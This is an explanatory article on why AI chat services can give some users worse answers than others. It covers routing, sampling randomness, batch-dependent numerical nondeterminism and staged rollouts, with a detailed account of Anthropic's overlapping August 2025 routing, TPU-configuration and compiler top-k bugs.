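# AI service faults that hit only some users and look like the model treating them differently

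## Why can the same AI model answer one user well and another badly?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most people use these models over the internet, through a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that runs them in data centres. Users see a single name, such as GPT-6 or Claude Sonnet 4, but the service behind it consists of many machines, several layers of product software and rules about what each account gets.

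Chance or a faulty machine can make an AI model answer one user well and another badly, even when both send the same request. Suppose two colleagues ask the same named model to repair a spreadsheet formula, using the same prompt at the same hour. One gets a correct repair with a clear explanation, and the other gets a confident answer that breaks the formula further. The second colleague may conclude that the model has adapted to him or that the company has singled out his account, and sometimes something like that has happened.

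### The path of a request

The request first passes through the harness, which is the product software around the model, such as a chat app, a coding tool or a developer's own program. Among other things, the harness determines which model will run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a menu in which the "Instant" setting runs GPT-6 Sol for paying users who select GPT-6, and GPT-5.6 Luna for users on the Free and Go plans. The "Pro" setting under the same GPT-6 label runs GPT-6 Astra. On the 200-dollar plan, a user who exhausts the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium level. Two people who compare notes on "ChatGPT" may therefore be using different models, and one person's model may change within a day.

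The harness then assembles the text that the model will receive, and the user's own sentence is often a small part of it. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the text begins with a hidden system message from the company (a system prompt is a set of standing instructions), followed by definitions of the available tools, the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Memory features add material from earlier chats. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food, which ChatGPT may take into account when the user later asks what to have for lunch. OpenAI's answers to questions about memory add that what the system draws from old chats can change over time, whereas an explicitly saved memory stays as it is. The model may therefore have received quite different texts for the two colleagues, even though they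 typed the same words.

Software called a load balancer then assigns each request to a server. In OpenAI's service, the assignment depends on how busy the machines are and on a hash of the request's opening tokens, a short code that is the same for identical openings. Requests with the same opening therefore tend to reach the same machine, which OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* calls "routing stickiness", but when too many arrive at once, the excess goes to other machines. Two users could be sent to different machines just because their standing instructions differ.

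The chosen server belongs to a server pool, a group of machines that have the same configuration and share a stream of requests. Pools can differ greatly from one another. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and that each kind needs its own optimisations. Anthropic says it aims for the same quality on all of them, but it has to achieve this again after every change, on every platform.

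One model name can cover dozens of configurations. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports a test of this at OpenAI, which attaches a configuration label to each reply in one of its older programming interfaces. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt repeatedly from one account, with every setting fixed, and collected 69,600 labels for six model names between March and May 2026. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different labels, and the most common label never covered more than 18.8% of the replies under its name. This held even for names that include a date, which developers treat as frozen versions. The labels do not measure the quality of an answer, and OpenAI has not published exactly what they mean, so the count cannot show that any configuration was worse than another. But a single account met dozens of configurations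 in two months, so two users can meet different ones for reasons unrelated to who they are.

On the server, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, usually for several people's requests together. A sampling step then draws one token, the server appends it to the text, and the process repeats, often hundreds of times for one reply. At this stage, users' requests can differ in the random draw and, less obviously, in which other requests are processed with them. The reply then passes back through the product, where further checks may affect it. OpenAI says that its safeguards for higher-risk biological and cybersecurity requests occasionally affect legitimate ones.

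### Four explanations for a difference

A lasting difference between two users could arise at almost any of these steps, but the possible causes fall into four groups.

| Explanation | What it means | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| User-adaptive behaviour | Answers differ because of what the system knows about the user, such as memory, instructions or chat history | Months ago Mara told the chatbot to keep everything simple. It now leaves the exceptions out of her tax question. |
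| Account-level setting | The service attaches a flag, test group, plan or restriction to an account, and this changes how it handles the account's requests | Jonas's account sits in a test group with a lower default thinking level, so his proofs have gaps. |
| Partial-population fault | A defect in the service affects only some users, sessions or requests at a given time | One server pool in ten runs a badly compiled build. Priya's request lands there and comes back with broken code. |
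| Global fault | A defect reaches everyone who uses the affected model or product version | A new system prompt contains a mistaken word limit, and every user of that version gets clipped answers. |

Mara and Jonas would have the same trouble on a borrowed laptop if they logged in with their own accounts, because the cause is in what the service has stored about them. Priya's trouble depends on where her request went, so it may vanish if she tries again tomorrow, and a stranger may have it instead. The mistaken word limit affects everyone on that version, though a user who never compares results with others would not know that. Trying a second account is therefore a natural test, but a limited one.

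Whether a difference was intended is a poor guide to which explanation applies. A flag that an employee set by mistake is still an account-level setting, because it applies to the account. A memory feature that retrieves the wrong fact about a user is still user-adaptive behaviour, even though it adapts badly. It is better to check whether the difference depends on the person's stored information, the account, the route of the request, or the version of the product.

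A company's public status page often doesn't settle whether a service fault is the cause. In October 2026, while the investigation was still under way, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected programming interfaces but gave no cause or estimate of how many users were affected. OpenAI also warns on the page that its availability figures are aggregates and that a customer's availability may vary with subscription tier, model and features. These figures also don't measure answer quality, since a server that promptly returns a wrong answer still counts as available.

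### Normal variation

All four explanations assume that there is a difference to explain. Often there is only chance, and it enters in two ways.

One familiar cause is sampling. The service draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same text can lead to different replies on the same machine. Companies trim the distribution first. Anthropic uses "top-p sampling", which keeps only the most probable tokens, enough of them to reach a cumulative probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. The remaining tokens can still include poor choices. Suppose, for illustration, that a reply has 20 points at which the model has an independent 2% chance of making a mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%, so a service with no fault would still give about one user in three a flawed reply to the same question.

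A parameter called temperature controls this randomness. When developers set it to zero, the server always picks the most probable token, but replies to the same prompt can still differ in practice.

The reason lies in rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result:

$$(a+b)+c \neq a+(b+c)$$

If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for every token.

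The order of the additions can change from one run to the next because the size of the batch, meaning the set of requests that the server processes together, varies, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. With a large batch, each processor core can add up one request's sum from beginning to end. With a small batch, some cores would stand idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and combines the parts afterwards, which changes the order. *LLM-42* (2026) gives essentially the same explanation. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a widespread account that attributes the change partly to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip, so that whichever finishes first gets added first. Horace He disputes this account because he repeated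 one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip and got the same result down to the last bit. No content passes from one user's request to another's, but the number of other people using the service at that moment can alter the last digits of the arithmetic, and no user can see or control that number.

Differences in those last digits can change much of a reply. Thinking Machines asked an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Once two replies differ in a single token, the model generates the rest of each from different text. When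 Thinking Machines substituted routines that add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies matched.

The fix slows the service down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds by default and 42 seconds with the better of his two fixed-order versions. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software frameworks for serving models have begun to adopt such routines, though the operator of a busy commercial service may well prefer the speed.

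Both of those birthplaces are correct, so the Feynman experiment measures a change in wording, not whether quality changes too. To measure accuracy, Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. On AIME'24, a small set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model varied across the set-ups with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. In one pair of diverging replies, the first set-up gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, a gap so small that a rounding error can reverse it. Storing each number with more digits (32 bits instead of 16) eliminated the variation in accuracy on that test.

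That 9-point figure is probably close to a worst case. On the larger MATH500 set, the same model varied by about 1 point, and none of the four models varied by more than 1.6. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes similar evidence from a commercial service, where thousands of completions from OpenAI's programming interface, generated with a fixed random seed, diverged at only a small number of token positions. There is also little reason to expect this rounding noise to consistently affect one person, because it changes with the load on the server and so should help and hurt the same user at different moments.

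One bad answer is weak evidence of a fault, and a short run of them is weaker evidence than it seems. If a service with no faults answers a certain kind of question badly 5% of the time, and a million people each ask three such questions in a day, about 125 of them will get three bad answers, assuming the answers are independent. Some of those people will post about it. Companies can also have trouble telling faults from chance. When complaints about Claude began in early August 2025, Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback, although one real fault was already in the system.

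### Releases that reach some users first

Companies also deliberately give users different versions through staged rollouts, in which a new version goes to one group and then to larger ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, paid subscribers got it before free and logged-out users, while business and university customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans had a seven-day period in which they could switch it on early. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it staggered the release to keep performance stable. According to OpenAI's release notes, GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in September 2026. The same notes list a Snake game that some users will see while an image generates, depending on platform and rollout. A difference in the model is harder to notice than a missing game, because users see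 only the model's answers.

A canary deployment is a staged rollout in which engineers release a change to a small group of users first and watch for problems, to limit the damage a defect can do before they withdraw it. Anthropic describes this as part of its ordinary process. Users in the canary group encounter any defect first, and they may have no way of knowing they are in that group.

In an A/B test, the company gives two groups different versions at the same time and compares the results. If the assignment is random and stays with the account, a user in one group can get shorter or weaker answers for weeks while a friend in the other group still gets the old ones. That would be an account-level setting, but not a response to anything the user did. Ristea and Mavroudis list A/B tests, selective rollouts and account-specific policies among the ordinary reasons people using the same model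 name can get different configurations. They offer these as possibilities; their data came from a single account and could not reveal differences between accounts.

A defect in a staged release affects more users as the release spreads, even if the code doesn't change. It might reach 2% of users on the first day and all of them once the release is complete, so a partial-population fault becomes a global one. A user in the first group who asks around may find no one with the same problem at first, but many people with it two weeks later.

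## How did a routing error degrade Claude for some users and spare others?

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's routing software began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. Many users never reached one of these servers, while others reached the same one repeatedly, so users' conflicting public reports could all be accurate. On September 17, Anthropic described the fault as the first of three bugs that had overlapped that summer. The other two affected how servers picked individual tokens and did not involve routing.

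### From 0.8% of requests to 16%

The wrong servers belonged to a pool that Anthropic had set up to give Sonnet 4 a longer context window, which is the largest amount of text a model can take into account at once. The window was about to grow from 200,000 tokens to 1 million. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) puts 1 million tokens at more than 75,000 lines of code, or dozens of research papers. Short requests should have stayed on the ordinary servers, but a routing error sent some of them to the long-context pool. At first this happened to about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests.

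Affected users had no reason to suspect that their requests were going to a long-context server. On its own API, Anthropic at first offered the long context window only to customers with custom limits or on a usage level called Tier 4, and it charged twice as much per input token once a prompt passed 200,000 tokens. Someone with a three-line question could be routed to one of these servers without requesting or paying for the feature.

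Claude is also available through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, and on both, the misrouting dates closely follow the arrival of the long context window. AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4 in Amazon Bedrock Expanded Context Window* (2025) announced the feature on August 12, and Anthropic counts misrouted Bedrock requests from that day. Vertex AI got the feature on August 26, and Anthropic counts misrouted requests there from August 27. It seems the error could affect a platform's users as soon as the platform had long-context servers to misroute requests to, though Anthropic doesn't draw this connection.

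On August 29, Anthropic made what it calls a routine load-balancing change, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context pool. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, twenty times the original share. Anthropic had not released a new model that day, and the routing bug was more than three weeks old, but it now affected more requests. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change.

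Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, and the rollout took until September 16 on its own platform and on Vertex AI, and until September 18 on Bedrock. (The Bedrock date is a day after the postmortem was published, so it was either a forecast or a later edit.) But on September 9, in *Model output quality* (2025), a report on its public status page, Anthropic had dated the bug from August 5 to September 4 and written that the fix was out and the incident resolved. By the postmortem's dates, the rollout was then still a week from completion on Anthropic's own platform and nine days from completion on Bedrock. The number of requests sent to the wrong servers after September 4 is unknown.

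Some users suspected that Anthropic had weakened the model to save money. The company denied this on its status page, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, read as a direct answer to those accusations. It repeated the denial in its postmortem, writing that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify a statement about intent, but the routing bug could make quality vary during the day without anyone intending it, since the share of misrouted requests changed enough for Anthropic to single out a worst hour. A user who found Claude worse in the evening than in the morning may have noticed a real difference even if Anthropic wasn't trying to save money.

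### Customers of Amazon and Google

Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud platforms. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004%, or one in 250,000, on Vertex AI. A company could therefore have relied heavily on Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI in the last days of August without a single misrouted request, while a developer using it directly from Anthropic had trouble every day.

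The three figures measure slightly different things. The 16% is for a single hour, the Bedrock figure is a peak of unstated length, and the Vertex AI figure covers almost three weeks. Ratios between them would be imprecise, but the gaps are too large for these differences to explain. Anthropic gives no reason for the gaps. Each platform may have had its own routing set-up or its own ratio of long-context to ordinary servers, and either could produce such gaps.

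This difference between users didn't depend on their prompts or their history with the model. It stayed the same for each customer, though, because a company that buys Claude through Google keeps doing so day to day. Someone who sent the same prompts through both routes would have seen the quality change with the account they used, even though neither account was flagged or restricted.

### Why follow-up requests return to the same server

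The harm was also uneven among people who used Anthropic's own service. The company says some users were affected more severely than others because its routing is "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-ups. Many services route this way, probably to save money and time.

A language model retains nothing between requests. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the company's programming tool Claude Code re-sends the entire conversation with every message, including the results of every tool the model has used. The fiftieth request in a session therefore contains the previous forty-nine exchanges, and a server would have to process them all again before generating any new text.

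It can avoid most of that work because of the way these models read text. For each token, the model computes a "key" $k$ and a "value" $v$, both lists of numbers. When it processes the token at position $t$, it compares that token's "query" $q_t$ with the key of every token so far, and it blends their values according to how well they match:

$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{i\le t}a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

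Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key, and the weight $a_{t,i}$ determines how much token $i$ contributes. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the conversation grows, and the server can store them in a KV cache. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the server reads the stored keys and values and processes only the new part. Companies offer this to customers as prompt caching.

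Caching saves a lot of processing in a long session. If each of 50 requests in a session adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, servers without a cache process $1{,}000\times(1+2+\dots+50)$, or 1,275,000 tokens. With a cache, they process only the 50,000 new tokens and read the rest from storage. In October 2025, Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide listed the price of storing tokens as 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and the price of reading them back as a tenth of it. At those rates, the customer pays for the equivalent of 185,000 tokens, about 15% of the full price. The provider's own savings are not public, but it would be unlikely to offer such a discount if reading from the cache saved it nothing.

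In OpenAI's service, the stored numbers sit on individual machines, and a request can reuse them only if it reaches a machine that holds a matching entry. A load balancer that spread each user's requests evenly over all machines would lose most of the savings. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests on to many model providers. According to its *prompt caching*, after a request that used caching, OpenRouter sends later requests for the same model to the same provider. It calls this "provider sticky routing" and gives cache hits as the reason. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't explain why its routing is sticky. Caching is the obvious candidate, but that is an inference from how other companies describe their services.

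Sticky routing usually makes related requests likely, but not certain, to reach the same server. At OpenAI, requests can overflow to other machines above about 15 a minute. On some older models, developers can label related requests with a key to help keep them together, but OpenAI warns that these keys "do not pin requests to a machine". Anthropic likewise says only that follow-ups were "likely" to return to the same wrong server.

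Anthropic has not published how long its router kept sending users back to the same server. In October 2025, its cache kept an entry for five minutes after its last use by default, and customers could pay for an hour instead. Google Cloud's *prompt caching* page lists the same five minutes for Claude on its platform. If the router's only purpose was to find the cache, a user who returned after the entry expired might have been assigned a server anew. But a company can set a routing rule to last longer than the cache.

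Anthropic's sentence is about a request and its follow-ups, and nothing in the postmortem suggests that Anthropic tied accounts to faulty servers or that a new conversation would go to the same faulty server as the previous one. Claude Code's current design shows how one account could have received both normal and degraded responses in the same afternoon. Each conversation includes the name of the folder the user is working in, so sessions in two different folders begin with different text and can't share a cache. If the router sends requests to the server that holds their cache, it would tend to return one project to a faulty server but not the other. The developer might then conclude that Claude is bad at the first project.

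Some of the damage can outlast the misrouting. The tool re-sends every earlier reply, so a wrong answer from a faulty server stays in the conversation after a healthy server takes over. The model may then correct the mistake or build on it. Anthropic's count of misrouted requests would not include a later answer spoiled by that mistake, because a healthy server produced it.

### Request share and user share

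Stickiness changes how many users a fault reaches, even when the fraction of requests affected (the request share) stays the same. The user share is the fraction of users who have at least one affected request.

Suppose each user sends 200 requests, in 4 sessions of 50, and 0.8% of server assignments go wrong. Suppose also, for now, that every misrouted request produces a bad answer and that healthy servers never do. If the load balancer assigns each request independently, the chance that a user meets at least one bad answer is

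$$1-(1-0.008)^{200}\approx 0.80$$

About 80% of users are affected, and the average is $200\times0.008=1.6$ bad answers per user. Most would shrug them off. Now suppose the load balancer picks a server once per session and every follow-up stays there. Each user then faces only four draws:

$$1-(1-0.008)^{4}\approx 0.03$$

About 3% of users are affected, but each gets about 50 bad answers because the fault lasts the whole session. The average over all users is still 1.6 bad answers, so an engineer who watched only the total could not tell the two services apart.

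If a user's $n$ requests depend on $k$ independent assignments and a share $p$ of assignments go wrong, the share of users who get at least one bad answer is $1-(1-p)^k$. The average number of bad answers per user is $pn$ regardless of $k$. Stickiness lowers $k$, so fewer users are affected. Real services probably fall between the two extremes, so the table also includes a case in which each follow-up stays on its server nine times out of ten and otherwise gets a fresh assignment.

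| Assignments that go wrong | How the service assigns follow-ups | Users with at least one bad answer | Average number of bad answers for those users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Independently | 80% | 2 |
| 0.8% | Same server 9 times in 10 | 17% | 9 |
| 0.8% | Always the same server within a session | 3% | 51 |
| 16% | Independently | Nearly 100% | 32 |
| 16% | Same server 9 times in 10 | 98% | 33 |
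| 16% | Always the same server within a session | 50% | 64 |

At 16%, independent assignment would give nearly everyone about 32 bad answers out of 200, and users would agree that the model had become worse. With fully sticky sessions, half of them would notice nothing. Around 38% would have one bad session, 11% would have two and a little over 1% would have three. About one user in 1,500 would be sent to a faulty server in all four sessions and get 200 bad answers in a row. That person would feel they had overwhelming evidence that the company had singled out their account, and a service with a million such users would have about 650 people in this position. Sticky sessions also protect people, since a session that starts on a healthy server tends to stay there.

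Anthropic's 16% share of misrouted requests lasted for an hour, and few people hold four long sessions in an hour, so the lower half of the table exaggerates what happened in August 2025. The assumption that every misrouted request gives a bad answer is also too strong. If only one in ten gives a noticeably worse answer, then at a request share of 0.8% with independent assignment, about 15% of users would see any effect. Nearly all of them would see a single odd reply, which they could not distinguish from ordinary chance. With fully sticky sessions, about 3% of users would still be affected, and each would get about five bad answers in the same session, a pattern that is easy to recognise.

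### What the 30% figure leaves open

Anthropic reported that about 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Eight days before the postmortem, it had referred on its status page to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the first counts people, the second counts requests, and Claude Code users send many requests. A reader who saw only the status page would have badly underestimated how many people the bug affected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* reported the 16% and left out the 30%, though the 30% is a better guide to a Claude Code user's chance of having encountered the fault.

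The 30% figure doesn't measure how badly those users were affected. In the formula above, a user share of 30% could come from about 44 independent assignments per user at a request share of 0.8%, or from just two at 16%. The actual request share moved between those values over the month, and some people use Claude Code all day while others open it once a week. The figure is consistent with most affected users getting one poor reply, but also with many losing whole afternoons. Anthropic says some users were affected more than others but hasn't published how many, or how the misrouted messages were distributed among them. It also gave no user share for people who used Sonnet 4 in the ordinary chat app, and "this period" could mean the whole month or only the days after August 29.

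The volume of complaints can't supply the missing information, because two other bugs were active for part of the time. InfoQ also quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, as writing that the service had already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. A user who had a bad week in August may have been affected by one or more of these problems, or may just have been unlucky.

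### Why the long-context servers may have answered worse

It is not obvious why a server that can handle a million tokens should do worse on a short question. Anthropic says that misrouting degraded responses, but it hasn't published the cause or size of the drop. It also hasn't said whether the long-context servers ran a different version of the model or the same version with different settings. Research on other models offers a plausible mechanism.

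The mechanism concerns how a model represents word order. A common method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, so that the match between two tokens reflects the distance between them. A model trained on short texts handles position 900,000 badly because its training didn't include the angles for that position. Engineers therefore rescale the angles. The simplest way is to divide every position by a fixed factor. With a factor of 4, the model processes a token 400 positions back as if it were 100 positions back. This keeps distant positions within the range covered in training, but it also changes the distances in short texts, which didn't need rescaling.

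Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026, handles 262,144 tokens by default and about a million with YaRN, a more refined form of rescaling, set to a factor of 4. The notable open-source programs for running models apply the same factor to every request, whatever its length. Qwen, which develops openly available models, warns in its notes to Qwen3.5 that this may affect performance on shorter texts, and advises operators to turn the setting on only when they need to process long ones. In *Clarifications on how to use YaRN*, a developer, Downtown-Case, asked about the setting for the older Qwen2.5. A member of the Qwen team replied that the team had tested the factor of 4 and that "shorter length accuracy may degrade". An operator who turned on such a setting for one pool of servers and then sent short requests there by mistake would see much the same symptoms as Anthropic's users reported.

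Further training on long texts repairs only part of the loss. *LongReD* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended Llama-3-8B, a small open model with an 8,192-token window, and compared its internal states with the original's on 1,000 texts that fitted the old window. On a scale where 1 means that the states point in the same direction, the version with a 128,000-token window scored 0.83 straight after the rescaling and 0.94 after training. Across a range of extended models, those that stayed closer to the original generally kept more of their score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with mainly short questions. During training, scores on short tasks recovered for roughly the first 32 steps, then declined as the model lost some of its earlier knowledge.

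When Dong and colleagues replaced half of the long training texts with short ones, the score on a programming test rose from 14.0% to 16.5%, and the MMLU score rose from 62.0% to 62.5%. The programming gain is only 4 problems out of 164, which is weak evidence that training on long texts harms programming most. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports a similar effect in models trained with different window lengths. Performance tended to stop improving, or to fall, once the training window was roughly 10 to 100 times as long as the average test text. A million-token window is 200 times as long as a 5,000-token request, which is beyond that range, though the paper describes the rule as approximate.

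None of this work examined Claude, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how Sonnet 4 represents positions or how it extended the window. The fault could equally have been an unfinished configuration on servers that had not yet launched publicly on August 5. Customers who had signed up for the long window presumably sent short prompts too, and the quality of the responses would help to decide between these explanations. If a trade-off built into the long-context version caused the harm, those responses should also have been worse, and should have stayed worse after Anthropic fixed the routing, unless the fix sent the short prompts back to the ordinary servers. Anthropic reported nothing about those responses.

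## How can a fault strike some requests and miss others?

Some Claude requests got worse answers in August 2025 because they went to the wrong servers. A request can also go wrong on the right kind of server. The cause may be the chip that runs the model, the instructions a compiler produced for that chip, the other requests in the same batch, or the load on the service at that moment. Users can't see any of these, and none of them depends on who the user is. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai have each described faults of this kind.

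### Thai characters in English answers

On August 25, 2025, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some of the servers for its own service, which ran on TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. Claude then began to put occasional Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's example is the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of an English reply. Other replies contained obvious syntax errors in code.

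The fault came from an optimisation that was meant to speed up the servers but occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear in that context. Suppose a Thai token should have a one-in-a-million chance of being picked at some point in an English sentence, and the fault raises this to 60%. The sampling step, working as designed, will then probably pick it. Top-p filtering won't remove the token, because it removes only improbable tokens and this one now has a high probability.

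A request was at risk only if it was sent to one of three models on Anthropic's own service within a certain period and ran on a TPU server. For Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the period ran from August 25 to 28. For Sonnet 4, it lasted until September 2, when Anthropic identified the problem and withdrew the change. Anthropic doesn't explain why the two Opus models recovered five days earlier. Since the company also runs Claude on chips from Amazon and NVIDIA, two people could use Sonnet 4 on the same afternoon with only one of them exposed.

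Running on a TPU doesn't seem to have been enough by itself to cause the fault. Anthropic had deployed the configuration only to TPU servers for its own API, so customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud escaped the fault, although Google makes the TPU.

Anthropic says a "small subset" of people who asked questions in English might have seen foreign characters, but it has not published what share of requests or users was affected. The symptom is distinctive, since a Thai greeting almost never appears by chance in an answer to a tax question. Still, a user who had once asked Claude for help with Thai might reasonably have assumed the model was drawing on that conversation. A syntax error is less distinctive, so a programmer who got one had little reason to suspect the servers.

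### A compiler bug that removed the likeliest token

At almost the same time, on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic deployed new code for selecting tokens on its TPU servers. The code exposed a bug in XLA, the compiler that translates programs into instructions for the TPU. The bug could make a server discard the best candidate for the next token and draw from the rest.

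Top-p sampling needs the candidate tokens sorted by probability, so that the server can add up their probabilities from the most likely down until it reaches the limit. Sorting them takes a lot of work for a model like Claude, which Anthropic splits across tens of chips or more, because each chip may hold only part of the list. Finding just the $k$ most likely tokens and ignoring the rest, an operation called top-k, takes less work. Anthropic used approximate top-k, which takes even less work but may get some of the less likely tokens wrong.

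A five-token example shows why that is normally harmless. Suppose the model has written "Take one tablet twice a" and there are five possible next tokens, with the invented probabilities in the table below. An approximate method can divide the tokens into bins, keep the most likely one in each bin and sort only those. If the bins are {day, week}, {night, month} and {year}, the method keeps "day", "night" and "year". The true top three are "day", "week" and "night", so it has wrongly kept "year" instead of "week". But "day" still has over a 98% chance of being chosen, and the method could not have dropped it, because the most likely token overall is always the most likely in its bin.

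The bug broke that guarantee. The next table shows what happens at a top-p limit of 0.99 when all five candidates are available and when the top-k step loses "day".

| Candidate | Model's probability | Chance when selection works | Chance when "day" is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| day | 96.0% | 96.4% | 0% |
| week | 1.6% | 1.6% | 40% |
| night | 1.2% | 1.2% | 30% |
| month | 0.8% | 0.8% | 20% |
| year | 0.4% | 0% | 10% |

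When selection works, the probabilities of the first four candidates add up to 99.6%, which passes the limit, so the server discards "year" and rescales the rest. When "day" is missing, the server picks among the other four in proportion to their original probabilities. Every possible answer is then wrong, and "year", which the filter should have removed, has a one in ten chance of being picked.

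Losing the most likely token does the most damage when the model gives it nearly all the probability. If the model had given "day" a probability of 99.9%, a working filter would have kept only that token. Without it, the server would have to choose among tokens with a combined probability of 0.1%. When several continuations are equally good, losing the most likely one may do no harm. After "The weather today is", for example, "pleasant" works as well as "lovely".

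#### How two number formats came to disagree

A workaround that Anthropic deployed in December 2024 had unintentionally hidden this bug. The company's engineers had found that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, when they should always have picked it. They wrote the workaround for that case and later traced the problem to a mismatch between two number formats.

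Claude's next-token probabilities are 16-bit numbers in the bf16 format. The part of the TPU that processes lists of numbers is built for a 32-bit format, fp32, so the compiler, XLA, can make a program faster by converting some operations to fp32. A compiler setting, `xla_allow_excess_precision`, permits this by default. The extra precision causes problems if only some of the operations use it.

The bf16 format keeps about 8 significant binary digits and fp32 keeps 24. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1/512 apart, or about 0.002. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.4010 and token B has 0.3998. In fp32, A is clearly ahead. In bf16, both round to the same number:

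$$0.4010 \rightarrow \tfrac{205}{512} \approx 0.4004, \qquad 0.3998 \rightarrow \tfrac{205}{512} \approx 0.4004$$

Tokens A and B tie in bf16, so a bf16 operation that breaks ties by position in the list may pick B as the most likely token, while an fp32 operation picks A. Pairs this close do occur, and "know" and "have" were even closer in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues.

According to Anthropic, this kind of disagreement sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. A cut-off could cause this. If one operation sets the cut-off at A's fp32 probability, 0.4010, and the next keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that high, then A is dropped because its bf16 probability is 0.4004, even though the cut-off was set from A's own probability.

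By August 11, 2025, Anthropic's engineers had reduced the problem to a small program that reproduced it. They concluded that the compiler was doing what its setting allowed, so their own code had to change. Later that month they deployed a rewrite that made the precision consistent and improved how the servers handled tokens near the top-p limit. They believed this fixed the root cause, so they removed the December workaround.

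They had repaired the precision mismatch. But the workaround had also been accidentally masking a deeper fault in the approximate top-k operation, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Once the workaround was gone, those results reached users.

#### Why the fault depended on the batch

The top-k operation failed only at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations. Anthropic hasn't published which ones, or why those were affected. The general reason is probably that XLA compiles instructions for inputs of a fixed size, so a batch of 8 requests and a batch of 16 can run through different instructions, and an error may be in only one set.

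The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on things that should not have mattered, such as which operations ran before or after the top-k step and whether debugging tools were on. Compilers often merge neighbouring operations to save time, so changing one can alter the instructions for the next. When Anthropic's engineers ran their test program on ordinary processors instead of TPUs, it gave the right results. On the TPU servers, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug could remove a token that was far more likely than any other, whereas the rounding differences in Thinking Machines' experiments only changed the choice when the top tokens were almost equally likely.

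The result could easily look like a pattern in one person's use. Suppose the fault appears only in batches of 13 to 16 requests, and one group of servers runs batches of that size from four to six in the afternoon. A developer who works in the mornings would never see the fault, while a colleague who works late would see it daily and might conclude that the company weakens the model when demand is high. But even heavier traffic would make the fault disappear, because the batches would grow beyond 16 requests.

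Anthropic confirmed the bug in only one model. Its evidence for the other two is weaker, as the table shows.

| Model | Status | Evidence | Change withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Confirmed | Anthropic observed the bug in this model | September 4 |
| Claude Opus 3 | Suspected | Users reported problems that fitted the bug | September 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Suspected | Anthropic investigated extensively but could not reproduce the bug | As a precaution; no date published |

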